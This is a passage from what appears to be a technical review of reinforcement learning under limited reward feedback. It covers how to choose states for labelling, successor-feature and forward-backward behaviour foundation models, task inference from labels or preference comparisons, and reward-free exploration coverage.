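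The learner never fits a reward function to the labels, so a label gives it no information about any other state, as in a lookup table. Since the labels contain no errors, the learner also has no reason to query a state twice.

The experiments compare several simple rules for choosing which states to label. The uniform rule picks states at random, while the visitation rule favours states that occur often in the data. The guided rule starts like the visitation rule and gradually shifts to states that lead, in one step, to the state with the highest estimated value so far. The table shows the average total reward over 100 runs when the learner may label 30% of the states. The last column shows the best result that any choice of that many states could give.

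| Environment | Guided | Visitation | Uniform | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | 5.8 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Tree | 12.8 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 17.8 |
| CliffWalk | −370 | −463 | −1,275 | −84 |
| FrozenLake | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| TwoRooms | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 1.0 |
| TwoRooms-Trap | −46 | −47 | −29 | 1.0 |

The guided rule does better than random choice in the first three environments and worse in the last three. Graph and Tree give a reward at every step, so labels at frequently visited states are useful immediately. In CliffWalk, the important labels are the penalties beside a cliff. A variant that favours the states visited by the latest learned policy does much better there, with −93, perhaps because a policy that keeps falling off the cliff leads the learner to label the states beside it.

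In TwoRooms, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal in the second room and nothing anywhere else. Unlabelled rewards count as zero, so labelling changes nothing unless the learner labels a state from which the agent steps onto the goal, and such states may be rare in the data. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the success of the uniform rule in such environments to bottlenecks like the doorway between the rooms, which the other rules tend to overlook. This can't be the whole explanation, because the reward at the doorway is zero whether or not the learner labels it.

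The uniform rule's average rewards fit this account. If only two states carry nonzero reward, as they would with a goal in a corner, the learner again has to find one good state among many. Labeling a random share p of the states finds at least one of the two with probability 1 − (1 − p)², which is 0.51, 0.75 and 0.91 for shares of 30%, 50% and 70%. The uniform rule's average rewards at those shares were 0.53, 0.72 and 0.91.

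Labelling some states at random before applying the guided rule is a partial remedy. With half the states labelled, this raised the guided rule's result in TwoRooms from 0.17 to as much as 0.60, but lowered it in Graph from 7.1 to 6.5 because the random labels replaced more useful ones.

The ranking also depends on how the learner treats unlabelled states. In a second version, the learner copies the recorded behaviour at these states instead of treating their rewards as zero. This reverses the earlier order in TwoRooms-Trap, where the guided rule now beats the uniform rule, −41 to −54. A rule for choosing labels is therefore hard to judge separately from the algorithm that uses the labels.

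The guided rule leaves much room for improvement. With only 10% of the states labelled in Tree, it earns 8.0, while the best choice of states earns 17.1, close to the 17.8 earned by labelling everything. The most valuable labels lie along the best paths, near them (so that the agent can recover from a mistake), and at states with large penalties. Chaudhari and colleagues found these sets by training policies on many different choices and measuring each policy's true total reward. Even their less demanding method, which adds the best state one at a time, would need 950 such measurements to choose 25 states out of 50. Those measurements also require rewards, so the method can show which labels matter but is not a practical way to reduce labelling.

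Larger problems require many labels. In a simplified version of the Atari game Breakout, the guided rule scored 7.1 with 15% of the states labelled and 17.4 with 45%, close to the 17.8 scored with all states labelled. The data contain 13,731 different states, so 45% is about 6,200 labels. The visitation rule does well in this game because the states it picks are also the ones that give reward. At the smallest number of labels tested, the states it picked contained six times as much reward as states picked at random.

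### Keeping the labels to fit a reward function

In a follow-up, *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva, 2026), the learner keeps its labels and fits a reward function to them, so one label can now inform it about many states. The learner assumes that the reward is linear in d features. It uses the same measure of uncertainty as Kong and Yang's bonus for linear models, σ = √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with the identity matrix (or a multiple of it) added to Λ.

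It also subtracts a penalty from the reward, as offline planners do from their value estimates. The estimated reward is the fitted value minus ασ, where α is a confidence factor, or zero if that is negative. With high probability this estimate never exceeds the true reward and falls short of it by at most 2ασ. The loss of the learned policy is then at most

Γ + (2α/(1 − γ)) · √(E_{π*}[σ²]).

Here γ is a number below 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay, and the average is over the pairs that the best policy visits. Γ is the planning error from the recorded transitions, and adding labels cannot reduce it.

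This bound depends only on uncertainty along the best policy's path, whereas Kong and Yang's greedy rule reduces uncertainty everywhere in the pool. Suppose the pool has a common pair with features (1, 0) and a rare pair with features (0, 1), and the learner has labelled the common pair nine times and the rare pair never. Then σ² is 0.1 for the common pair and 1 for the rare pair, so the greedy rule picks the rare pair. But if the best policy visits the common pair 99% of the time, another label there lowers σ² from 0.1 to 0.091 and the weighted average by 0.009. A label at the rare pair lowers σ² from 1 to 0.5 but the weighted average by only 0.005.

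The best policy is unknown while the learner is still choosing labels, so the proposed method, SURE, uses a substitute. It takes the recorded transitions with the highest estimated values as targets. Each candidate then receives a weight ρ that is large if the current policy, starting from the candidate, tends to pass through features like those of the targets. A tenth of the weight comes from how often the data contain the candidate, in case the value estimates are wrong. SURE picks the candidates with the highest score

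ρ · σ²/(1 + σ²).

Zhang and colleagues first tested SURE in linear MDPs, where its assumptions hold exactly, with 48 states, four actions and eight known features. SURE reached 95% of the full-label performance with 12 labels, while random choice needed 132. Eight exact labels with independent features determine the reward at all 192 state-action pairs, so 12 is close to the minimum for learning the whole reward. A learner that discarded its labels would have to choose among the 48 states one by one.

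The next experiments used larger tasks, where the features have to be learned from data and the linear assumptions may fail. The table shows the share of recorded states that had to be labeled under each rule to reach 95% of the full-label performance, averaged over 50 runs. The uncertainty rule does not use the weight ρ. Information-directed reward learning (IDRL) is a 2021 method that prioritizes labels that help distinguish between the best candidate policies.

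| Task | SURE | IDRL | Uncertainty only | Guided | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2d-medium | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.96% | 1.74% | 2.25% |
| Maze2d-large | 0.15% | 0.64% | 2.79% | 3.28% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah-medium-replay | 0.71% | 6.18% | 2.49% | 6.64% | 7.06% |

SURE needed 10 to 19 times fewer labels than random choice. The guided rule did little better than random choice on two tasks and worse on the third. It goes only one step back from the most valuable state, a short distance in a large maze.

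These percentages are shares of very large datasets. Maze2d-medium has about two million transitions, so 0.20% is about 4,000 labels, and the 2.25% needed with random choice is about 45,000. At four seconds per label, 4,000 labels would take a person about four and a half hours, and 45,000 would take 50. In these experiments, the program revealed the rewards stored in each dataset, so no person gave any labels. A person could easily say whether the ball is at the goal in the mazes, but few could give the exact reward of a running robot at a single instant.

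The HalfCheetah result needs particular caution because Shin and colleagues reached 95% of the full score on this dataset with a constant reward. SURE's advantage there also shrinks at the lower target. To reach 80% of full performance, SURE needed 0.30% and random choice 0.36%. Zhang and colleagues used a different planning algorithm, so the constant-reward result may not carry over. Random choice also needed 7% for the higher target, which suggests that a badly learned reward can do worse than a constant one. Still, they didn't compare SURE with a constant reward, so it's unclear how much of the robot's performance comes from labels. The maze results are stronger evidence because Shin and colleagues found that an uninformative reward fails in Maze2d-medium.

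SURE also requests labels in many batches instead of one. It starts with 64 labels chosen at random, then requests 64 more at a time and trains a new policy after every batch. Reaching 95% of full performance in Maze2d-large takes about 6,000 labels, so the teacher has to be available for more than 90 rounds. On that task, SURE used about 20 times as much computation as random selection but needed 30 times fewer labels to reach 90%. The extra computation is worthwhile if labels are expensive and the teacher can wait between batches.

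The theory doesn't show that a constant number of queries is enough either. For a version of the rule that is given the pairs to weight, the part of the loss that depends on labels falls as 1/√B after B labels, up to logarithmic factors. Reducing that part to ε takes on the order of 1/ε² labels, as it does for other real-valued rewards with noisy labels.

### Recordings that already contain the task

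Both studies of label selection start from existing recordings, often made with help from the reward that the learner is supposed to lack. Chaudhari and colleagues first computed or trained an expert policy with the true reward, then recorded a roughly even mix of its actions and random ones. In Breakout, they varied the mixture and measured the score obtained with the guided rule.

| Share of expert actions | Different states recorded | Score, 15% labelled | Score, all labelled |
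|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99,254 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 30% | 26,255 | 16.3 | 17.8 |
| 50% | 13,731 | 7.1 | 17.8 |
| 70% | 7,110 | 4.3 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 3,535 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the coverage of the data largely determines how good the final policy is. The definition of coverage from reward-free exploration, which compares how often the data contain a state-action pair with how often some policy could reach it, fits their results better than a count of different states does. The purely random recordings contain by far the most different states, but they are useless even with every reward known. A random player soon misses the ball, so its recordings probably contain few of the situations that arise later in a good game. The purely expert recordings show little of what happens after a mistake.

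The larger tasks in the SURE study vary in the same way. The HalfCheetah recordings come from training an agent that had access to the true reward, and in a smaller two-room task, half of the recorded actions follow the shortest path to the goal. Only the mazes come close to exploration without a reward, since a planner moved the ball to a series of random places. But people had designed that planner by hand, and it could already navigate the maze.

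These results therefore provide little evidence about how well label selection works on data from an agent that had to explore by itself. Random play is the only recording method in the Breakout table that uses no reward, and it explores much less effectively than the algorithms with coverage guarantees. Kong and Yang's simulation combines deliberate reward-free exploration with later query selection, but it has at most 70 different pairs to query.

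## Policies trained before the reward is known

In the methods so far, the agent computes its policy while the teacher answers queries or afterwards. It can also do most of this work beforehand by training a family of policies on reward-free data, one for each reward function of a certain form. It then needs the teacher's labels only to choose the right policy from the family. Researchers call such a family a behaviour foundation model. Using it on a new task is called zero-shot reinforcement learning, because the agent does no further training once it knows the reward.

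### Successor features

Most of these models rest on successor features, which Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*, trace to work by Barreto and colleagues in 2017. Suppose that a function φ describes each state by d numbers. The successor features of a policy π are the totals of these numbers that the agent can expect to collect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π:

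ψ^π(s, a) = E_π[ φ(s_0) + γφ(s_1) + γ²φ(s_2) + … ],

where s_0 = s and γ is the discount, a number slightly below 1. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, r(s) = zᵀφ(s), the same weights turn the feature totals into the total reward, zᵀψ^π(s, a). The agent can therefore evaluate a policy for any such reward without running it again.

For example, the two features of a walking robot might be its forward speed and torso height. The table gives made-up successor features for three policies and each policy's total reward under three sets of weights.

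| Policy | Successor features | z = (1, 0) | z = (0, 1) | z = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | (9, 2) | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Stand | (0, 8) | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Walk | (6, 6) | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Each set of weights has its own best policy. In a real model, one neural network takes both the state and the weights z as input, so it represents a continuum of policies π_z. During training, the agent draws many values of z and, for each one, adjusts π_z to choose the action with the largest zᵀψ(s, a). The vector z both describes a task and selects the policy for it.

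### Forward-backward representations

Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward method (2021) learns the features from the recorded transitions, so nobody has to choose them. It starts from the successor measure M^π(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after taking action a in state s and then following π. The expected discounted total reward is the sum over all states s′ of M^π(s, a, s′) times the reward at s′.

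The method trains two neural networks, F and B, so that

M^{π_z}(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s′) ρ(s′),

where ρ(s′) is the share of the recorded data at s′. Training needs no reward, because the visits from now on must equal the present visit plus γ times the visits expected from the next state. Multiplying both sides by r(s′) and adding over s′ gives

Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ z_r, where z_r = Σ_{s′} ρ(s′) B(s′) r(s′).

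The agent trains π_z to choose the action with the largest F(s, a, z)ᵀz. When z = z_r, this quantity is π_z's expected total reward under r. A policy that always chooses the action that maximizes its own expected total reward is optimal, so π_{z_r} is optimal for r.

The factorisation can be exact if F and B have as many dimensions as there are states. In practice they have far fewer (50 in the model used by Rupf and colleagues), so the factorisation can represent only some patterns of visits and some rewards accurately.

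### Identifying the task by regression

The outputs of F are themselves successor features, for features obtained by rescaling B. In both approaches, identifying the task comes down to finding d weights. The learner collects labels r_i at some states s_i and picks the z that minimises

Σ_i (r_i − zᵀφ(s_i))².

Suppose there are ten million recorded states and two features. If the teacher gives an exact reward of 0.3 at a state with features (1, 0) and 0.5 at one with features (0, 1), then z = (0.3, 0.5). These two labels determine the rewards at all ten million states. For example, the reward at a state with features (2, 1) must be 2(0.3) + 0.5 = 1.1, so the learner doesn't have to ask for it.

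Noise increases the number of labels needed. If each answer has a random error of typical size σ, labelling each of the two states n times leaves an error of about σ/√n in each weight. With d features, and so d weights to estimate, N labels at randomly chosen states leave a mean squared error of about σ²d/N in the predicted rewards, regardless of how many states were recorded. With d = 50 and σ = 0.1, a typical error of 0.02 takes 1,250 labels and an error of 0.01 takes 5,000.

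The required accuracy matters, as it does for other real-valued rewards. Rounding the estimates, as Kong and Yang do, is no help, because the rounded reward is generally not a weighted sum of the features and no policy in the family was trained for it.

Standard practice uses far more labels than these figures suggest. Rupf and colleagues' reference method fits z to 50,000 labelled states, which would take a person about 55 hours to label at four seconds each. Most of this work uses simulators, so researchers have had little reason to use fewer labels. Rupf and colleagues point out that labelling is laborious when somebody has to judge success from a camera image, and that the original training data may be proprietary or no longer available.

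### Collecting labels while acting

Their method, OpTI-BFM, starts with a trained model and no labels. The agent acts in the environment, receives a reward label at every step, and updates its least-squares estimate ẑ. As before, Λ is the sum of φφᵀ over the labelled states, plus a multiple of the identity matrix. At each step the agent follows the policy π_z with the highest score

ψ(s, z)ᵀẑ + β√(ψ(s, z)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ ψ(s, z)).

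The first term is the agent's estimate of the policy's reward. The second is large if the policy would collect features that the labels haven't yet covered, and β sets its weight. The agent can't check every z, so it scores 128 candidates drawn from the region consistent with the labels so far.

In the walking robot example, suppose the agent has 100 labels from states with features (1, 0), its estimate is ẑ = (0.5, 0), β is 1, and Λ includes the identity matrix once. Running scores 4.5 + 2.2 = 6.7, standing 0 + 8.0 = 8.0 and walking 3.0 + 6.0 = 9.0. The agent therefore walks, which earns the known reward for speed while it finds out whether height is rewarded too. If it is not, the agent switches to running.

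Rupf and colleagues prove that the total loss over n episodes, compared with always using the right policy, is of order d√n, up to logarithmic factors. The average loss per episode therefore falls to ε after about d²/ε² episodes. These rates do not depend on the number of states or actions, because the agent has already learned the environment.

The proof assumes that pretraining succeeded completely, so that the successor features are exact and every π_z is optimal for its own reward. It also assumes that the task's reward is linear in the features apart from random noise, and that the agent finds the exact z with the highest score. The theorem covers only a slower version of the method that changes policy between episodes.

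The experiments relaxed all of this. They used three simulated robots with four tasks each, and a forward-backward model trained on ten million transitions. The transitions came from random network distillation (RND), which rewards the agent for reaching states where a network's predictions are still poor. OpTI-BFM matched the reference method within five episodes, using 5,000 labelled steps where the reference method used 50,000. LoLA, which searches for a good z by trial and error and ignores the linear structure, improved more slowly.

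In one variant, the agent requests a label only when log(1 + φᵀΛ⁻¹φ) is at least some threshold κ, rather than at every step. In the easier tasks, this gave the same performance with less than a tenth of the labels, though the agent needed more episodes to find states that met the threshold. The determinant argument for linear reward classes gives an upper bound on the number of requests. With 50 features, feature vectors of length at most 1 and κ = 0.1, the agent makes at most about 1,800 requests, however long it runs. More accurate weights require a smaller κ and therefore more requests.

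OpTI-BFM departs from the two-phase protocol because the agent returns to the environment after exploring. When Rupf and colleagues fitted z to equal numbers of labelled transitions, transitions collected by OpTI-BFM tended to give better policies than those from RND's task-blind exploration. But the RND transitions also worked, and they beat transitions collected by policies chosen at random from the family. A learner limited to recorded transitions could use the same rule to choose which ones to label, though it would need more labels.

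### Rewards that the features cannot express

Suppose the walking robot's new task is a backflip. The robot may have the same speed and torso height halfway through a flip as in a crouch, so zᵀφ gives both states the same reward for every z. More labels at these states only improve the learner's estimate of their average reward. The reward class is again misspecified, but the problem is worse here because even a learner that knew the true reward of every state would find no policy in the family trained for that reward.

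Rupf and colleagues extend their bound to rewards that aren't exactly linear in the features. If the features can only match the true reward to within ζ at each step, the average loss per episode can include a term of order ζd, which doesn't shrink with more episodes. OpTI-BFM did well on benchmark rewards that aren't exactly linear in the learned features, but its score is relative to a reference policy from the same family, also chosen by least squares. The score therefore doesn't show how much reward both policies fail to earn.

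*Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that least squares can overlook a better policy in the family. For example, suppose there is a single feature φ, which is 1 in 99 ordinary states with reward 0.1 and −1 in one goal state with reward 1. The least-squares weight is (99 × 0.1 − 1)/100 = 0.089. Because this weight is positive, the predicted reward is lowest at the goal, and the agent avoids it. Any negative weight would send the agent to the goal but would fit the 99 ordinary states worse.

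The loss from using a wrong reward r̂ splits into the same three brackets as before. The middle one can't be positive, and the outer two combine into

Σ_s (M̂(s) − M*(s)) (r̂(s) − r(s)),

where M̂ and M* count the visits of the chosen and the best policy. The loss is small if the predicted rewards are accurate, or if the two policies visit the same states in spite of wrong predictions. Least squares pursues only the first of these, and it gives most weight to the states that are most common in the data.

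Tu and colleagues' method, BLS, starts from the least-squares weights and adjusts them in 500 small steps. One part of its objective pushes the predicted rewards of high-reward states above those of all other states, and the other part keeps the predictions close to the least-squares fit. In the one-feature example, the first part pushes the weight below zero.

On nine simulated navigation and manipulation tasks with sparse rewards, BLS raised the success rate, averaged over five kinds of learned features, from 28.7% to 35.1%. On 20 tasks with denser rewards, the average score rose from 563 to 619. BLS doesn't reduce the number of labels used, which is 10,000 labelled states on these tasks and 50,000 for a simulated humanoid. A user must decide how strongly to hold the weights near the least-squares fit, and the best setting depends on how sparse the reward is.

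The obvious remedy for missing features is to learn more of them. Tu and colleagues trained models with different numbers of features for a maze task while keeping the number of labels fixed. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Number of features | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 70.9 | 74.3 | 59.2 | 25.3 | 9.2 | 22.0 |
| BLS | 84.7 | 87.7 | 87.5 | 82.1 | 79.6 | 82.7 |

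With 500 features, least squares almost always fails. BLS reaches 79.6% with the same trained model, so the family contained a good policy that least squares failed to select. Part of the decline may come from having to estimate more weights from the same labels. But the labels contained no noise and there were still 20 per feature, so the poor fit between the features and the reward probably matters more.

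### Adapting the model to the task

Another approach is to change the model once the task is known. Sikchi and colleagues proposed two such methods in 2025, LoLA and ReLA, which both require further interaction with the environment. ReLA trains a small extra network to correct for the part of the reward that the features miss. Tu and colleagues, who developed a competing method, gave each method 20 labelled episodes per task on the nine sparse-reward tasks. ReLA averaged 20.8% and LoLA 27.7%, both below plain least squares. These results are weak support for adaptation, but the test was hard because an agent that rarely reaches the goal sees few informative rewards in 20 episodes.

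Fine-tuning on recorded data has better evidence behind it. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), the teacher compares pairs of recorded segments. The learner assumes the teacher prefers the first segment with probability σ(zᵀ(b_1 − b_2)), where b_1 and b_2 are the averages of B(s) over the two segments and σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. It then finds the z that makes the teacher's answers most probable. This is an easy optimisation over a few hundred numbers at most, and the learner doesn't need a separate reward network.

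The learner can stop there and use π_z. In the full method, it also uses the comparisons to adjust B and keeps training F and the policy on the recorded transitions, now for this one task. The table gives average scores over four tasks in each environment, with 2,000 comparisons per task. The maximum score per episode is about 1,000. Walker and Quadruped are simulated robots, and in PointMass a ball moves between four rooms.

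| Environment | Shin and colleagues | Selecting z only | Selecting and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 254 | 533 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 663 | 847 |
| PointMass | 337 | 69 | 571 |

Fine-tuning helps in every environment without any extra answers. The Quadruped results are further evidence that the fixed family was the obstacle. On those tasks, an unmodified forward-backward model with 10,000 true reward labels scored 562, while the fine-tuned model scored 826 with comparisons drawn from the same number of transitions. On the Walker tasks, the unmodified model with true rewards scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned model, 720 against 699, so the family was already adequate there. These results don't show that fine-tuning recovers rewards outside the original features, because the improvement may also come from training the policy for one task instead of thousands.

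Few comparisons may be enough. Cutting the number from 2,000 to 200 lowered the Quadruped score by only about 10%. At four seconds each, 200 comparisons would take a person about 13 minutes, though here a program made them using the true reward. Yang and colleagues also tested their method on three manipulation tasks, using existing collections of human comparisons. It scored higher than the better of two rival methods on two tasks (89.0 against 75.1, and 71.2 against 70.0) and lower on the third (70.2 against 76.3).

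The error bound has two parts. The first grows with the number of features and falls as the number of comparisons grows, provided that the comparisons cover all the feature directions. The second is the error of the pretrained policies, which more comparisons can't reduce. Fine-tuning is meant to reduce this second part, but it takes computing time for each new task. On the Walker tasks, it took about an hour to overtake the strongest competing method.

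### Coverage during pretraining

Even after fine-tuning, the policy scored only 6 on the PointMass task with the goal in the bottom-right room, compared with 927 for the top-left room, where the ball starts. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the limited information in the comparisons and to the recordings, in which RND had visited some rooms much less than others. Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They applied the forward-backward method to tasks with several known objectives and suspect that it did poorly because purely reward-free exploration doesn't favour the states that matter for those objectives. They instead let the objectives guide exploration, which is possible only if the objectives are known by that stage.

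Without such knowledge, the agent has to cover everything. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, propose an exploration method called ROVER. Let μ(s) be the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s. When the states are few enough to list, ROVER looks for the policy with the smallest

Σ_s μ(s)².

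With four states, the sum is 0.25 if the agent divides its time equally and 0.52 if it spends 70% of its time in one state and 10% in each of the others. In larger environments, ROVER learns features and also penalises time spent in different states with similar features.

The sum of squares penalizes unvisited states less than the sum of logarithms used in reward-agnostic exploration. If a policy divides its time equally among 99 of 100 states and never visits the last, the sum of squares is 0.0101, compared with 0.0100 for equal time in all 100, while the sum of logarithms falls to minus infinity. A small sum of squares therefore doesn't guarantee that the data contain a rare but important state.

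To compute μ, the agent needs a model of the transitions, which has no data about places the agent hasn't recorded. A simple model predicts a vector of zeros there, so going to those places appears to lower the sum. In a test where the agent kept only its latest batch of data, the policy trained with this model went back and forth between the first rooms. ROVER instead sends all unsupported predictions to an imaginary "sink" state with its own penalty. With this change, the agent expanded into new rooms and kept visiting the old ones.

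In small simulated mazes and rows of rooms, ROVER covered every state with fewer samples than the other methods tested, including RND. Its final policy could then cover the environment again with about a tenth of the samples used in the first exploration. Several other methods also visited many states during training, but their final policies stayed in one region.

That second advantage matters less in the two-phase protocol. ROVER trains one exploring policy, not a family, for tasks in which the agent learns the reward only by reaching the goal again. If a teacher can label recorded states, varied recordings are useful even if the last policy has forgotten how to reach some of them. The faster coverage during exploration is more relevant to a behaviour foundation model, but the evidence so far comes from small environments with four actions. Pratticò and colleagues leave continuous actions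 and larger benchmarks to future work.
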